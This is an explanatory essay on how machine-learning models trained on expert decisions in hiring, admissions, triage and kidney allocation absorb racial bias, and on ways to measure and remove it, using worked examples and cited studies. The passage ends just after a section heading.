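# Removing Learned Racial Bias from Models Trained on Expert Moral and Professional Judgements

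## Models trained on expert verdicts, and what counts as racial bias in them

A verdict-trained model is a machine-learning model trained on the past decisions of human judges, such as doctors' diagnoses, admissions officers' scores, or an ethics committee's approvals and refusals. Organisations use such models when they have many past decisions but no independent way to check which were correct. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give hiring, university admissions and content moderation as typical fields. A verdict-trained model can reproduce the judges' skill, along with any influence of an applicant's or patient's race on their judgements.

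In outline, developers train a model by first collecting past cases, say several thousand job applications, and turning each one into inputs that a computer can handle, such as years of experience, degree and the text of the cover letter. They attach a label to each case, which is the answer they want the model to reproduce, here the expert's yes or no. A fitting procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers on the past cases come close to the labels. The result is a rule for judging new applications, though often one that nobody could write down in words. The rule returns either a verdict or a score that becomes a verdict once somebody picks a cut-off.

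Computer scientists call this supervised learning, and they often call the labels "ground truth", which overstates their accuracy. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) points out that labels supplied by medical experts may reflect the experts' unconscious biases or substandard care. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement, in which each label reflects both the property of interest and the mental, social and situational influences on the person judging. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish the property from those influences.

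### Three things a model could get right

People have to say what a model's verdicts should match before they can call it biased. Developers could choose the experts' actual decisions, later outcomes, or the decisions the experts would make if they were well informed and impartial.

Recorded decisions are easy to use because they already exist in bulk. Later outcomes look more objective because they don't depend on the expert's opinion. For a damaged knee, developers can fit a model to the radiologist's grading of the X-ray or to the pain the patient reports. But outcomes are sometimes missing, since a firm learns how people perform only if it hires them, and Isley and colleagues add that "success" in a job is ambiguous. Outcomes can also introduce racial bias. Isley and colleagues cite the use of predicted health spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients on average spend more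 than equally sick Black patients, so a model trained on spending underestimates Black patients' need. Many moral verdicts have no later outcome to check them against. For example, nothing that happens after an ethics committee refuses a request would show whether the refusal was right.

Most people who call a recorded verdict biased are comparing it with an informed and impartial verdict, which nobody has recorded. The closest substitute is a record of what experts say they look for. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff of a master's programme in public policy to list 396 measures that the officers considered important. Such a list doesn't specify how much weight each measure should have, and biased labels can distort the weights.

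They treated the real admissions scores of 1,112 applicants as correct and then added an artificial advantage for men, so they knew exactly how far the labels were from the truth. Because their evidence concerns gender and a bias they created themselves, their reasoning can be applied to race more safely than their numbers can.

### The panel example

An invented case illustrates the same point with simpler arithmetic. A panel reads 1,000 applications, 800 from white applicants and 200 from Black applicants. The two groups are equally qualified, and half of each deserves a place on the shortlist. The panel shortlists 50% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants. Its only mistake is to reject some deserving Black applicants.

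| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Deserving applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants the panel shortlists | 400 | 60 |
| Deserving applicants the panel rejects | 0 | 40 |
| Undeserving applicants the panel shortlists | 0 | 0 |

Suppose developers train a model on these 1,000 verdicts. They would usually measure its accuracy by how often it agrees with the labels. A model that copies the panel exactly, including its 40 wrongful rejections, scores 100%. A model that shortlists every deserving applicant and nobody else disagrees with the panel in 40 cases and scores 96%. A developer who looks only at this measure will therefore reject the fair model as the worse one.

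### What "racial bias" can mean

Race is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that law or shared morality excludes from a decision. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, sets out six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. The most common is that race has little or nothing to do with the quality that selectors are trying to assess. That account is weaker where race does carry some statistical information, so other reasons are needed there. One is that a group average is a needlessly coarse way to judge a person when finer evidence is available. Another is that the group may differ today because of past injustice, and an adverse decision would compound that injustice.

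If racial bias is wrong only because race is irrelevant, removing the influence of race should make verdicts more accurate. But if it is wrong because it compounds injustice, then according to the chapter, a decision-maker may sometimes owe people a less accurate prediction.

Four definitions cover most of what people measure:

- A judge or model makes direct use of race when race itself changes the verdict, as when two files match line for line and only the one marked "white" gets through.
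- It uses race through a proxy when a permitted input that carries information about race changes the verdict, as when a model with no access to race marks down a postcode where most residents are Black.
- Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, hold when each racial group receives favourable verdicts equally often, so that if 50 of 100 white applicants get through, 50 of 100 Black applicants do too.
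- Equal error rates hold when deserving people in each group face wrongful rejection equally often and undeserving people wrongful acceptance equally often, so that a panel which turns away one in ten deserving white applicants also turns away one in ten deserving Black applicants.

Direct use and proxy use concern how a verdict is reached, while selection rates and error rates measure only the results. US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of race, and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one racial group more than others even though nobody applies it by race.

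Proxy use is the hardest of the four to define, since almost any input correlates with race to some degree. *Relative notions of fairness* starts with the easy case of a decision-maker who deliberately sorts people by a proxy such as their names. It then turns to an employer who wants an accounting credential that is more common in some groups. If the credential does little for the employer's stated goal and still excludes a group, relying on it comes close to relying on group membership. A model can learn to use such proxies without anyone intending it, because they help it match the labels.

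In the panel example, selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. Wrongful rejection rates differ by 40 points, because the panel rejects 40% of deserving Black applicants and no deserving white ones. It accepts no undeserving applicants from either group. Shortlisting the 40 deserving Black applicants it rejected would equalise both selection and error rates, but only because the same share of each group (half) is deserving. When those shares differ, an imperfect algorithm generally can't satisfy all the popular measures of fairness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains.

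Real data doesn't record what each candidate deserved. If 50% of one racial group and 30% of another are shortlisted, the difference could come from panel members reacting to race, from their reacting to a college, or from a real difference in qualifications. We can't tell which from the rates alone.

### The paired test

The paired test gets around this by experiment. The tester gives a judge or model two cases that differ only in a signal of race, usually the name, and compares the verdicts. Both versions deserve the same verdict, whatever it is. This fits what *Relative notions of fairness* calls individual fairness, treating people alike when they are alike in the respects that matter for the task, provided everyone agrees that race isn't one of them. The test also doesn't depend on motive. A selector who dislikes Black applicants fails it, and so does one who relies on a belief about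 group averages.

The measure is a subtraction:

P(yes given white) − P(yes given Black)

A positive result means that the white version does better. Among *n* pairs, both versions get a yes in *a* pairs, only the white version does in *b*, only the Black version does in *c*, and neither does in the rest. The white rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the Black rate is (*a* + *c*)/*n*, so subtracting the Black rate from the white rate gives (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Pairs with matching verdicts therefore affect the size of the gap, by adding to *n*, but not its direction.

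In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to fictitious candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, each with one white-named and one Black-named candidate. It gave both candidates the same verdict in about 94% of pairs. Only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443, so the yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named candidates.

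If names made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether chance could plausibly explain the split of 953 to 443. It takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs. The result here is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

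If the panel read all 1,000 files twice, once under a white name and once under a Black name, and treated them as it treated the original applicants, the 500 undeserving files would fail both times. The 500 deserving files would all pass under the white name, but only 300 would pass under the Black name. The result would be 200 split pairs, all favoring the white name, and a 20-point gap in pass rates.

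The same logic applies to a model that returns a score. Isley and colleagues define bias as the average difference between the model's predictions for the same case presented in two ways. This definition makes explicit that bias is always relative to a particular manipulation. Bias with respect to a change of name is a different quantity from bias with respect to a change of name, clubs and schools.

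This is also the test's main weakness. If developers remove names from the panel's files and train a model that rejects the same 40 deserving Black applicants because of the colleges they attended, swapping names will produce no gap, but the selection rates will still be 50% and 30%. The test can rule out an effect of names, but race can still affect the model's decisions through other information in the files.

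Some philosophers have a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length. If race is partly made up of social facts, such as income or exposure to policing, then no two people can match in everything except race, and the comparison rests on a mistake about what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a version of this argument. Weinberger replies that we can still ask a causal question about signals of race instead of race itself. His answer seems good enough for the paired test, but the test then supports only a claim about how a judge responds to a name, which is narrower than a claim about all the ways race affects an applicant's chances.

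### How human employers do on the test

Economists have used this kind of test on employers for decades. An employer might notice the same résumé arriving twice, so the experimenters send different résumés of similar quality and assign the names at random. The résumés in each pair still differ in other ways, but those differences average out over thousands of applications.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known American experiment. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and each pair had one white-sounding name and one Black-sounding name. The researchers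 took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and ran a street survey in Chicago to check that people associated them with the intended race. They used names because other signals of race, such as membership of a minority association, might have conveyed more than race.

Résumés with white names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 points, or 50% in relative terms. A white name raised callbacks by as much as an estimated eight additional years of experience. About 88% of advertisements showed equal treatment, mostly because 83% produced no callback for anyone. As with split pairs, the direction of bias shows only in the remaining 12%, with 8.4% of all advertisements favouring white names and 3.5% favouring Black names.

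They also found that a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names but only 0.51 for Black names, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The racial gap was therefore wider for stronger résumés, which a fixed penalty for Black names would not explain and a single gap figure would not show.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they counted callbacks, not job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work. A name might also suggest social class, though they found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

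Kline, Rose and Walters ran a far larger experiment, published in 2022 as *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name in each pair, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of about 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black rate. Gao and colleagues attribute a figure of 1.6 points to the same experiment, which they describe as the gap within employers, but Kline and colleagues' headline estimate is 2.1.

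The invented panel's gap of 20 percentage points is much larger than any in these experiments, but its relative gap is not so far from the one Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004. The panel's white applicants are 67% more likely to succeed than its Black applicants, compared with 50% in the 2004 study. Kline and colleagues found a much smaller relative gap, partly because applicants in their study heard back much more often. They also suggest that very large firms may discriminate less.

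The variation between firms may matter more than the average to anyone training a model. Kline and colleagues estimate that the racial gap has a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap, and that the most discriminatory fifth of companies account for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The national average is therefore a poor guide to how much bias the labels contain when a model is trained on one company's hiring records.

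## How a model picks up racial bias from the people it learns from

A model trained on a panel's verdicts can reproduce the panel's racial bias only if the verdicts differ by race among cases that are otherwise alike and the inputs contain some information about race. Without that information, the model cannot penalize one group in particular.

Giving the model race directly meets the second condition. Suppose developers train a model on the panel's 1,000 verdicts, with race as the only input. The best fit to those verdicts is each group's shortlisting rate, so the model scores every white applicant at 50% and every Black applicant at 30%. If the developers add qualifications, the scores become more accurate but the penalty remains, because race still helps predict how the panel judged equally qualified applicants.

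### The St George's program

St George's Hospital Medical School in London ran a program of this kind in the 1980s. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that the school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places, interviewed about a quarter of them, and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. The school therefore rejected most applicants on their written applications alone.

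Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its selectors, set out to automate the paper stage. He mainly wanted to save time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, but he also hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how his colleagues made their choices, wrote a program to match them, and kept modifying it until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

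*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the school's old admission files as the program's training data. This stretches the term a little, because Franglen fitted the program to them by hand, but the principle was the same.

The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and that women lost three points on average.

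In November 1986 Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, ran what amounts to a paired test. He recalls in a blog post that he asked William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications, to enter the same candidate twice. The candidate scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. High scores counted against applicants, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would not. Collier was writing more than thirty years later about a single application, but the 18-point difference he reports equals the 15 points for a name plus the three for being a woman.

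Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and a minister told Parliament four days later that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures, as Hansard (1988) records. The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The Commission decided against serving a formal non-discrimination notice.

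People inside the school had known about the problem for years. Evans raised it in 1984, and Collier quotes an internal memo recording that Evans's manager told him to keep it confidential. When staff reviewing the program asked why it used names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, which was a reason to worry because they could repeat the bias in earlier decisions.

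The editorial stresses that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. Franglen's method makes that very likely. The 90–95% match, which IEEE Spectrum also describes as a rate of agreement, is much weaker evidence. In the panel example, a model with none of the panel's racial bias agrees with the panel in 96% of cases. A program could therefore match the St George's selectors 95% of the time and still be considerably fairer than they were, or considerably harsher on the minority of applicants with foreign names. The school could have found out which only by comparing the program's decisions with the selectors' within each group.

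Oddly, St George's admitted more ethnic-minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many of these students got in through clearing, the round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-white entrants and 11% of its white ones. Those students had earned the grades, which suggests that the program and the selectors it copied had underrated applicants like them. Because clearing raised the number of minority students, anybody who checked only the make-up of the student body would have found nothing wrong.

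The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selection should know what such a program contains, and that the national application form should add a question about race. The editorial called it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them, but without that information nobody could compare racial groups' chances of selection.

### When developers leave race out

The obvious repair is to delete race, along with surnames and birthplaces. How much this achieves depends on what remains in the file.

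Suppose 160 of the panel's 200 Black applicants live in district D, and so do 80 of its 800 white applicants. The panel shortlists 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, regardless of where they live. Developers then train a model on the panel's verdicts and give it each applicant's district but not their race.

| | District D | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 160 | 40 |
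| White applicants | 80 | 720 |
| Black applicants shortlisted | 48 | 12 |
| White applicants shortlisted | 40 | 360 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 88 of 240 (36.7%) | 372 of 760 (48.9%) |

The model's best prediction is 36.7% for anyone in D and 48.9% for anyone else. Four-fifths of Black applicants live in D, so their average score is 0.8 × 36.7 + 0.2 × 48.9, or 39.1%. A tenth of white applicants live there, so white applicants average 47.7%. Deleting race has cut the gap between the two groups' averages from 20 points to 8.6.

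The remaining gap affects different people. White residents of D now score 36.7%, although the panel shortlisted half of them. Black applicants who live elsewhere score 48.9%, up from the 30% the panel shortlisted. A name-swap test would not detect either difference.

The size of the remaining gap is the product of three numbers:

panel's gap × [P(D given Black) − P(D given white)] × [P(Black given D) − P(Black given elsewhere)]

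The remaining gap here is 20 × 0.70 × 0.614 = 8.6. The 0.70 measures how differently the two groups are spread across the city, and the 0.614 measures how much an address reveals about race. Their product is 0.43, so 43% of the gap survives. As developers add more inputs, that fraction becomes the share of the variation in race that the inputs jointly explain, as long as the panel's verdicts don't otherwise depend on them. If the inputs identify race perfectly, deleting race leaves the whole gap in place. If the panel's gap is zero, the inputs do no harm by this route, however much they reveal about race.

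A gap in average scores can also grow when the scores are turned into decisions. Say the organisation shortlists the 460 highest-scoring applicants, the same number as the panel did. Everybody outside D outranks everybody in D, so all 460 places go to people among the 760 who live elsewhere. If a lottery breaks the ties, 54.5% of white applicants and 12.1% of Black applicants get through, a gap of 42 points. No sensible developer would rank people by district alone, and a model with good information on qualifications would do less damage. Still, a developer could report that removing race had more than halved the gap in scores when the system had doubled the gap in decisions.

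### How much ordinary data reveals about race

Districts are a familiar proxy for race that a careful developer would look for, but other inputs seem unrelated to race. In *Bias in vital signs* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues tried to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive-care patients in American hospitals from their heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, so that the model couldn't rely on one group being older or sicker.

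The best model reached an AUC of 0.74 for distinguishing Black from white patients. Given one random patient from each group, it ranks them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was also 0.74 for Hispanic against Black patients, and 0.67 for Hispanic against white patients.

Part of the explanation is the equipment. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, give different readings on darker skin. When the model used heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings instead of blood pressure, it reached 0.72. With oxygen measured directly from an artery, it reached only 0.60. But the model still reached 0.64 using only invasive measurements, which depend less on such devices, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

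An AUC of 0.74 is far from certainty, and the same model did no better than chance among patients with heart failure. Matching also left the researchers with a small sample. The result is still hard to act on, because hospitals can't simply delete the inputs. A developer can drop postcodes from a hiring model without losing much, but an intensive care model would be useless if it ignored blood oxygen.

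Velichkovska and colleagues showed that the information is available, but they didn't train a model on doctors' decisions to test whether it would use that information. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and Cato (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that models could still identify the patient's race, while human experts reading the same notes could not. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still perpetuated racial bias in treatment decisions. An expert's approval of a redacted file is therefore weak evidence that the clues to race are gone, even though having someone read the file is the natural way to check it. Free text contains many such clues, and language models can also infer race from the name of a college or from dialect.

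Some inputs are both proxies for race and good evidence. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) gives insurance status, earlier emergency visits and unstable housing as examples. They help predict how a patient will fare, and they also reflect unequal access to care. Deleting them would remove both kinds of information.

Isley and colleagues therefore base their models' predictions on interpretable measures that are meaningful in the field, rather than searching an application for things to delete. Their models produced smaller disparities between groups and also chose better cohorts. Such measures can still correlate with race, so this approach reduces the influence of race on predictions without eliminating it.

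### Labels that already differ by race

Proxies for race can pass bias to a model only if the training labels are biased. Emergency triage is one of the better-documented cases of such bias. In most American emergency departments, a nurse gives each arriving patient an Emergency Severity Index score from 1, the most urgent, to 5, the least. The index has few objective criteria, so the score depends heavily on the nurse's judgement. Hospitals store many of these scores, which makes them tempting as training labels.

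*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits for five common complaints at seven emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. Nurses rated Hispanic patients as less urgent than white patients for all five complaints, and Black patients as less urgent for all but shortness of breath. For chest pain, the average triage score was 2.55 for white patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where higher scores mean less urgent.

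These small differences matter because most patients get a 2 or a 3, and a 2 puts a patient in line for the next available bed. If every patient got one of those two scores, a difference of 0.07 would mean that 7 more patients in every 100 got a 3 and waited longer.

The main alternative explanation is age. The white patients had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients, and chest pain is more likely to be serious in an older person. Among patients under 50, the difference between Black and white patients with chest pain was 0.06, almost as large as before. For falls, the difference shrank from 0.20 to 0.10. So age seems to account for about half of the difference for falls and very little of it for chest pain.

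Joseph and colleagues also compared the care patients received after triage. They used the billing units that American hospitals assign to a visit, which rise with the complexity of the examination, tests and treatment. Black patients with chest pain averaged 4.32 units and white patients 3.55. If Black patients had been less ill, as their triage scores implied, we'd expect them to average fewer units than white patients. The evidence isn't conclusive, because doctors may order extra tests when they struggle to communicate with a patient, and an earlier study had found more intensive visits among white patients. But it makes the triage scores harder to defend as accurate. Joseph and colleagues think machine learning could make triage fairer, but warn that models trained on scores like these could reinforce the disparity.

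*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to copy the triage decisions of nurses in Bordeaux and tested it for sex bias, though not for racial bias. The model agreed with the recorded scores about as well as human triage experts agree with one another. A second language model then rewrote each of 72,444 records with the patient's sex reversed. The female version was about 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. In an American dataset, the difference was 2.2 points.

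The swap moved the French scores by about 0.01 points on average on the five-point scale, which is unlikely to matter to any individual patient. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses about nurses' decisions, and do not treat the result as proof of how nurses behave at the bedside.

They also retrained the model on records from which they had removed all references to sex, and the gap disappeared. It would have disappeared even if the model were still biased, because the test works by changing references to sex and the retrained model never receives any. Likewise, in the district example the name-swap gap is zero but the score gap is 8.6 points. To find out whether the retrained model still underrates women, someone would have to compare its scores with an independent measure of how ill the patients were, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out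 that triage has no agreed standard of that kind.

### Why a model trained on outcomes can reverse the bias

People often shorten this to "bias in, bias out". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* summarises an account by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, in which a system reproduces bias if its labels record discriminatory decisions or if it learns from a biased sample of cases. Rambachan and Roth (2020) agree about the labels, but show in *Bias In, Bias Out* that a biased sample can have the opposite effect.

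They consider situations, such as hiring, in which nobody learns how a case would have turned out unless a decision-maker acts. In Rambachan and Roth's model, a biased employer hires an applicant when

E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* + *τR*

*Y* is how well the person would perform. *X* is what the file records, and *U* is what the employer notices but the file leaves out, such as how the applicant comes across in an interview. *R* is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. The left side is the employer's best estimate of performance, *c* is the threshold for white applicants, and *τ* is the amount added to that threshold for Black applicants. A larger *τ* means a more biased employer.

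A developer who wants to automate hiring can then choose among three targets. Assume that the deserving applicants in the panel example are those who would succeed, and that the organisation hires everyone the panel shortlists.

| What the model predicts | Cases used | Average score, white and Black | As bias grows, Black applicants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's decision | All applicants | 50% and 30% | fall |
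| Selected and then successful | All applicants | 50% and 30% | fall |
| Success | Selected applicants only | 100% and 100% | rise or stay the same |

A model trained to predict the panel's decisions copies the panel's bias directly. The middle row shows the result when a developer records missing outcomes as failures. The 40 deserving Black applicants whom the panel rejected never got the chance to succeed, so the data lists them as failures.

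In the last row, the data excludes rejected applicants. Everyone the panel selected from either group turned out well, so nothing in the data would lead the model to score Black applicants lower. The panel's bias reduced the number of Black applicants in the training data from 200 to 60, but it didn't make any of their labels wrong.

A model trained on the outcomes of people who were hired can learn the reverse of the employer's bias. Suppose many applicants have identical files but come across differently in person. Among both Black and white applicants, a third have a 90% chance of succeeding, a third 70% and a third 50%. The employer can tell these groups apart in person, but the files don't record the difference. It hires white applicants whose chance is at least 50%, which is all of them, and 70% succeed. It hires Black applicants only if their chance is at least 70%, which is the top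 two-thirds, and 80% of those hired succeed. The model will therefore score a Black applicant at 80% and a white applicant with the same file at 70%. If the employer becomes more biased and raises the bar for Black applicants to 90%, their score rises to 90%.

The difference the model has learned between the groups is an effect of the higher bar. Both groups have a 70% chance, so the model's scores for Black applicants become less accurate as they become more favourable. The same mechanism can also hurt Black applicants. If an employer sets a lower bar for them, as under an affirmative action policy, those it hires will do somewhat worse on average than white applicants with the same files, and a model trained on their outcomes will mark Black applicants down.

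Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of more than 4 million police stops and 350,000 searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. A biased officer searches Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, so bias adds Black people to the data instead of removing them. The researchers used only stops that had led to a search, and simulated police forces with different levels of bias by discarding searches below a chosen level of risk. They also hid the officers' stated reasons from the model. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted whether an officer would search, or whether an officer would search and find contraband, placed more of them there. Because the outcomes were real but the variation in bias was simulated, the exercise confirms that the mechanism works on realistic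 data but doesn't show how often it operates in practice.

If race is left out of the model's inputs, the effect depends on how much the other inputs reveal about it. If they reveal race completely, the same reversal occurs, and proxies for race then help the group that suffered the discrimination. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

This reassurance depends on an assumption, which Rambachan and Roth state openly, that the outcome is measured without bias. Records of contraband meet this assumption if officers don't plant it or overlook it. But success at work is often measured by a manager's rating, which can carry the same prejudice as the hiring decision. Health spending has a similar problem as a measure of medical need. The theory also covers only employers who set a higher bar for one group, knowingly or not. Rambachan and Roth note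 that stereotypes, or noisier judgements about one group, might lead to different results. An ethics committee's refusals have no separate outcome to train on, so a model has to learn from the decisions, and everyone agrees that it inherits the bias in that case.

### Asking for facts instead of verdicts

Developers who distrust labellers' verdicts and have no data on outcomes could ask labellers only for facts. The labellers would record whether a case has certain features, and a fixed rule would turn those features into a verdict. This seems to keep the labellers' prejudices out.

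In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking people factual questions yields the same verdicts as asking them directly whether a rule was broken. They invented four simple codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and was applied to 2,000 images or comments. For each item, twenty online workers said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. Another twenty saw the code and said whether the item broke it.

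The factual questions produced more violations under every code, although the two methods should logically agree. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the factual labellers what the labels were for did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels wrongly reported violations more often, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have with 20–40% of their training labels corrupted.

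Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgement. Misjudging a dog's size matters little if you're only describing the dog, but it matters more if the owner may have to give it up. Racial prejudice can't explain the result, since nobody's race is at issue in a photograph of a dog or a meal.

The experiment still bears on race because it shows one place where bias could enter. If an admissions officer gives borderline white applicants the benefit of the doubt more often than borderline Black applicants, direct verdicts will contain that difference. Factual labels might avoid it, but they would lead to stricter decisions for everybody. This is conjecture, since the experiment used online workers and invented rules and made no comparison by race. Factual labels can also be biased. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example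 of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending whose training data recorded who was arrested again, which depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

They conclude that developers should collect new verdicts from people judging under conditions designed to limit bias, rather than reuse old decisions or rely on facts alone. This costs far more than using an organisation's existing files, and it will help only if experts reach different verdicts under those conditions.

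## Whether experts would endorse race as a factor on reflection

Correcting a model overrides some of the judgements of the experts who trained it. In the panel example, the corrected model would shortlist 40 applicants whom the panel turned down, and the panel could fairly ask what justifies that. Developers might appeal to the law or to their own idea of fairness. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued instead that the correction brings the model closer to what the panel members already believe, an answer the panel would find harder to dismiss.

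Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, put this briefly while discussing who should get a donated kidney. If people consistently say that race should not matter, but a model of their choices shows that it does, developers can update the model to ignore race and so reflect the consensus. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Experts say that race should not count in the decision.
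2. A model of their verdicts shows that it does count.
3. Faced with this conflict, the experts would side with their principle after thinking it over.
4. So a model without the influence of race is closer to what the experts hold than a model that copies them.

The argument's premise is that the experts think race is irrelevant, not that it is irrelevant. It depends on what the experts would reflectively endorse, meaning what they would accept as a factor after learning that it influenced their verdicts and thinking it over. If they would endorse the influence of race, removing it would take the model further from their views.

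### The kidney-allocation method

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, turned this idea into a full method. They call it "artificial improved democracy" because it starts from surveys of people's opinions and then corrects them for common errors. They begin with a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney and no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. A model of his judgements, collected in calmer conditions and corrected for bias, could predict what he would decide if he were rested and impartial. If the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to stop and think, but he would still make the decision.

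The researchers start by asking people which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They planned to ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators. Asking what should not count identifies biases that people themselves recognise, so the researchers don't have to impose their own list. They then merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the result. This sorts the features into relevant, irrelevant and disputed.

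To find out how much each feature counts, the researchers construct conflicts, because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much weight each deserves. One patient might gain more years of life from the transplant, for instance, while the other has more children to look after. Participants choose between the two or flip a coin, and a coin flip suggests that they see no significant difference. A machine-learning model then works out the weights from many such choices. A standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

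ln[P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = sum over all features of *β* × (A's value − B's value)

Each *β* is the weight on one feature. Suppose a judge sees pairs of patients who differ only in race and picks the white patient 60% of the time. The weight on race is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If each extra year of life has a weight of 0.05, this judge treats being white as worth about eight extra years of life. Hardly anyone would openly say that, and the method relies on people rejecting it once they see it.

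Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest hiding race from the participants, as in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. They would also withhold race from the model. Because a postcode could still carry racial information, the researchers would then compare the chances of getting a kidney for Black and white patients whose other features are the same, and correct the model for any remaining gap. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that this check requires someone to hold data on race.

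The check needs a more precise definition than the paper gives. If "other features" means everything in the file, a model with no access to race will always show a gap of zero, just as it does on a name swap. The comparison can detect a gap only if it holds constant the features on the relevant list, such as urgency and time spent waiting, and lets the postcode vary.

Hiding race from participants also makes it impossible to test the argument's premise that race would influence them. The 2020 version uses the model to reveal that influence, so it requires showing race to participants and removing its weight afterwards. In the district example, this would also work better than deleting race before training, which left 8.6 points of the 20-point gap. The panel responded to race and not to addresses, so a model given both would put all the weight on race, and treating every applicant as having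 the same race would remove the whole gap. But if the panel had penalised the district itself, that weight would remain.

### Ideal observers and the Marshall Hypothesis

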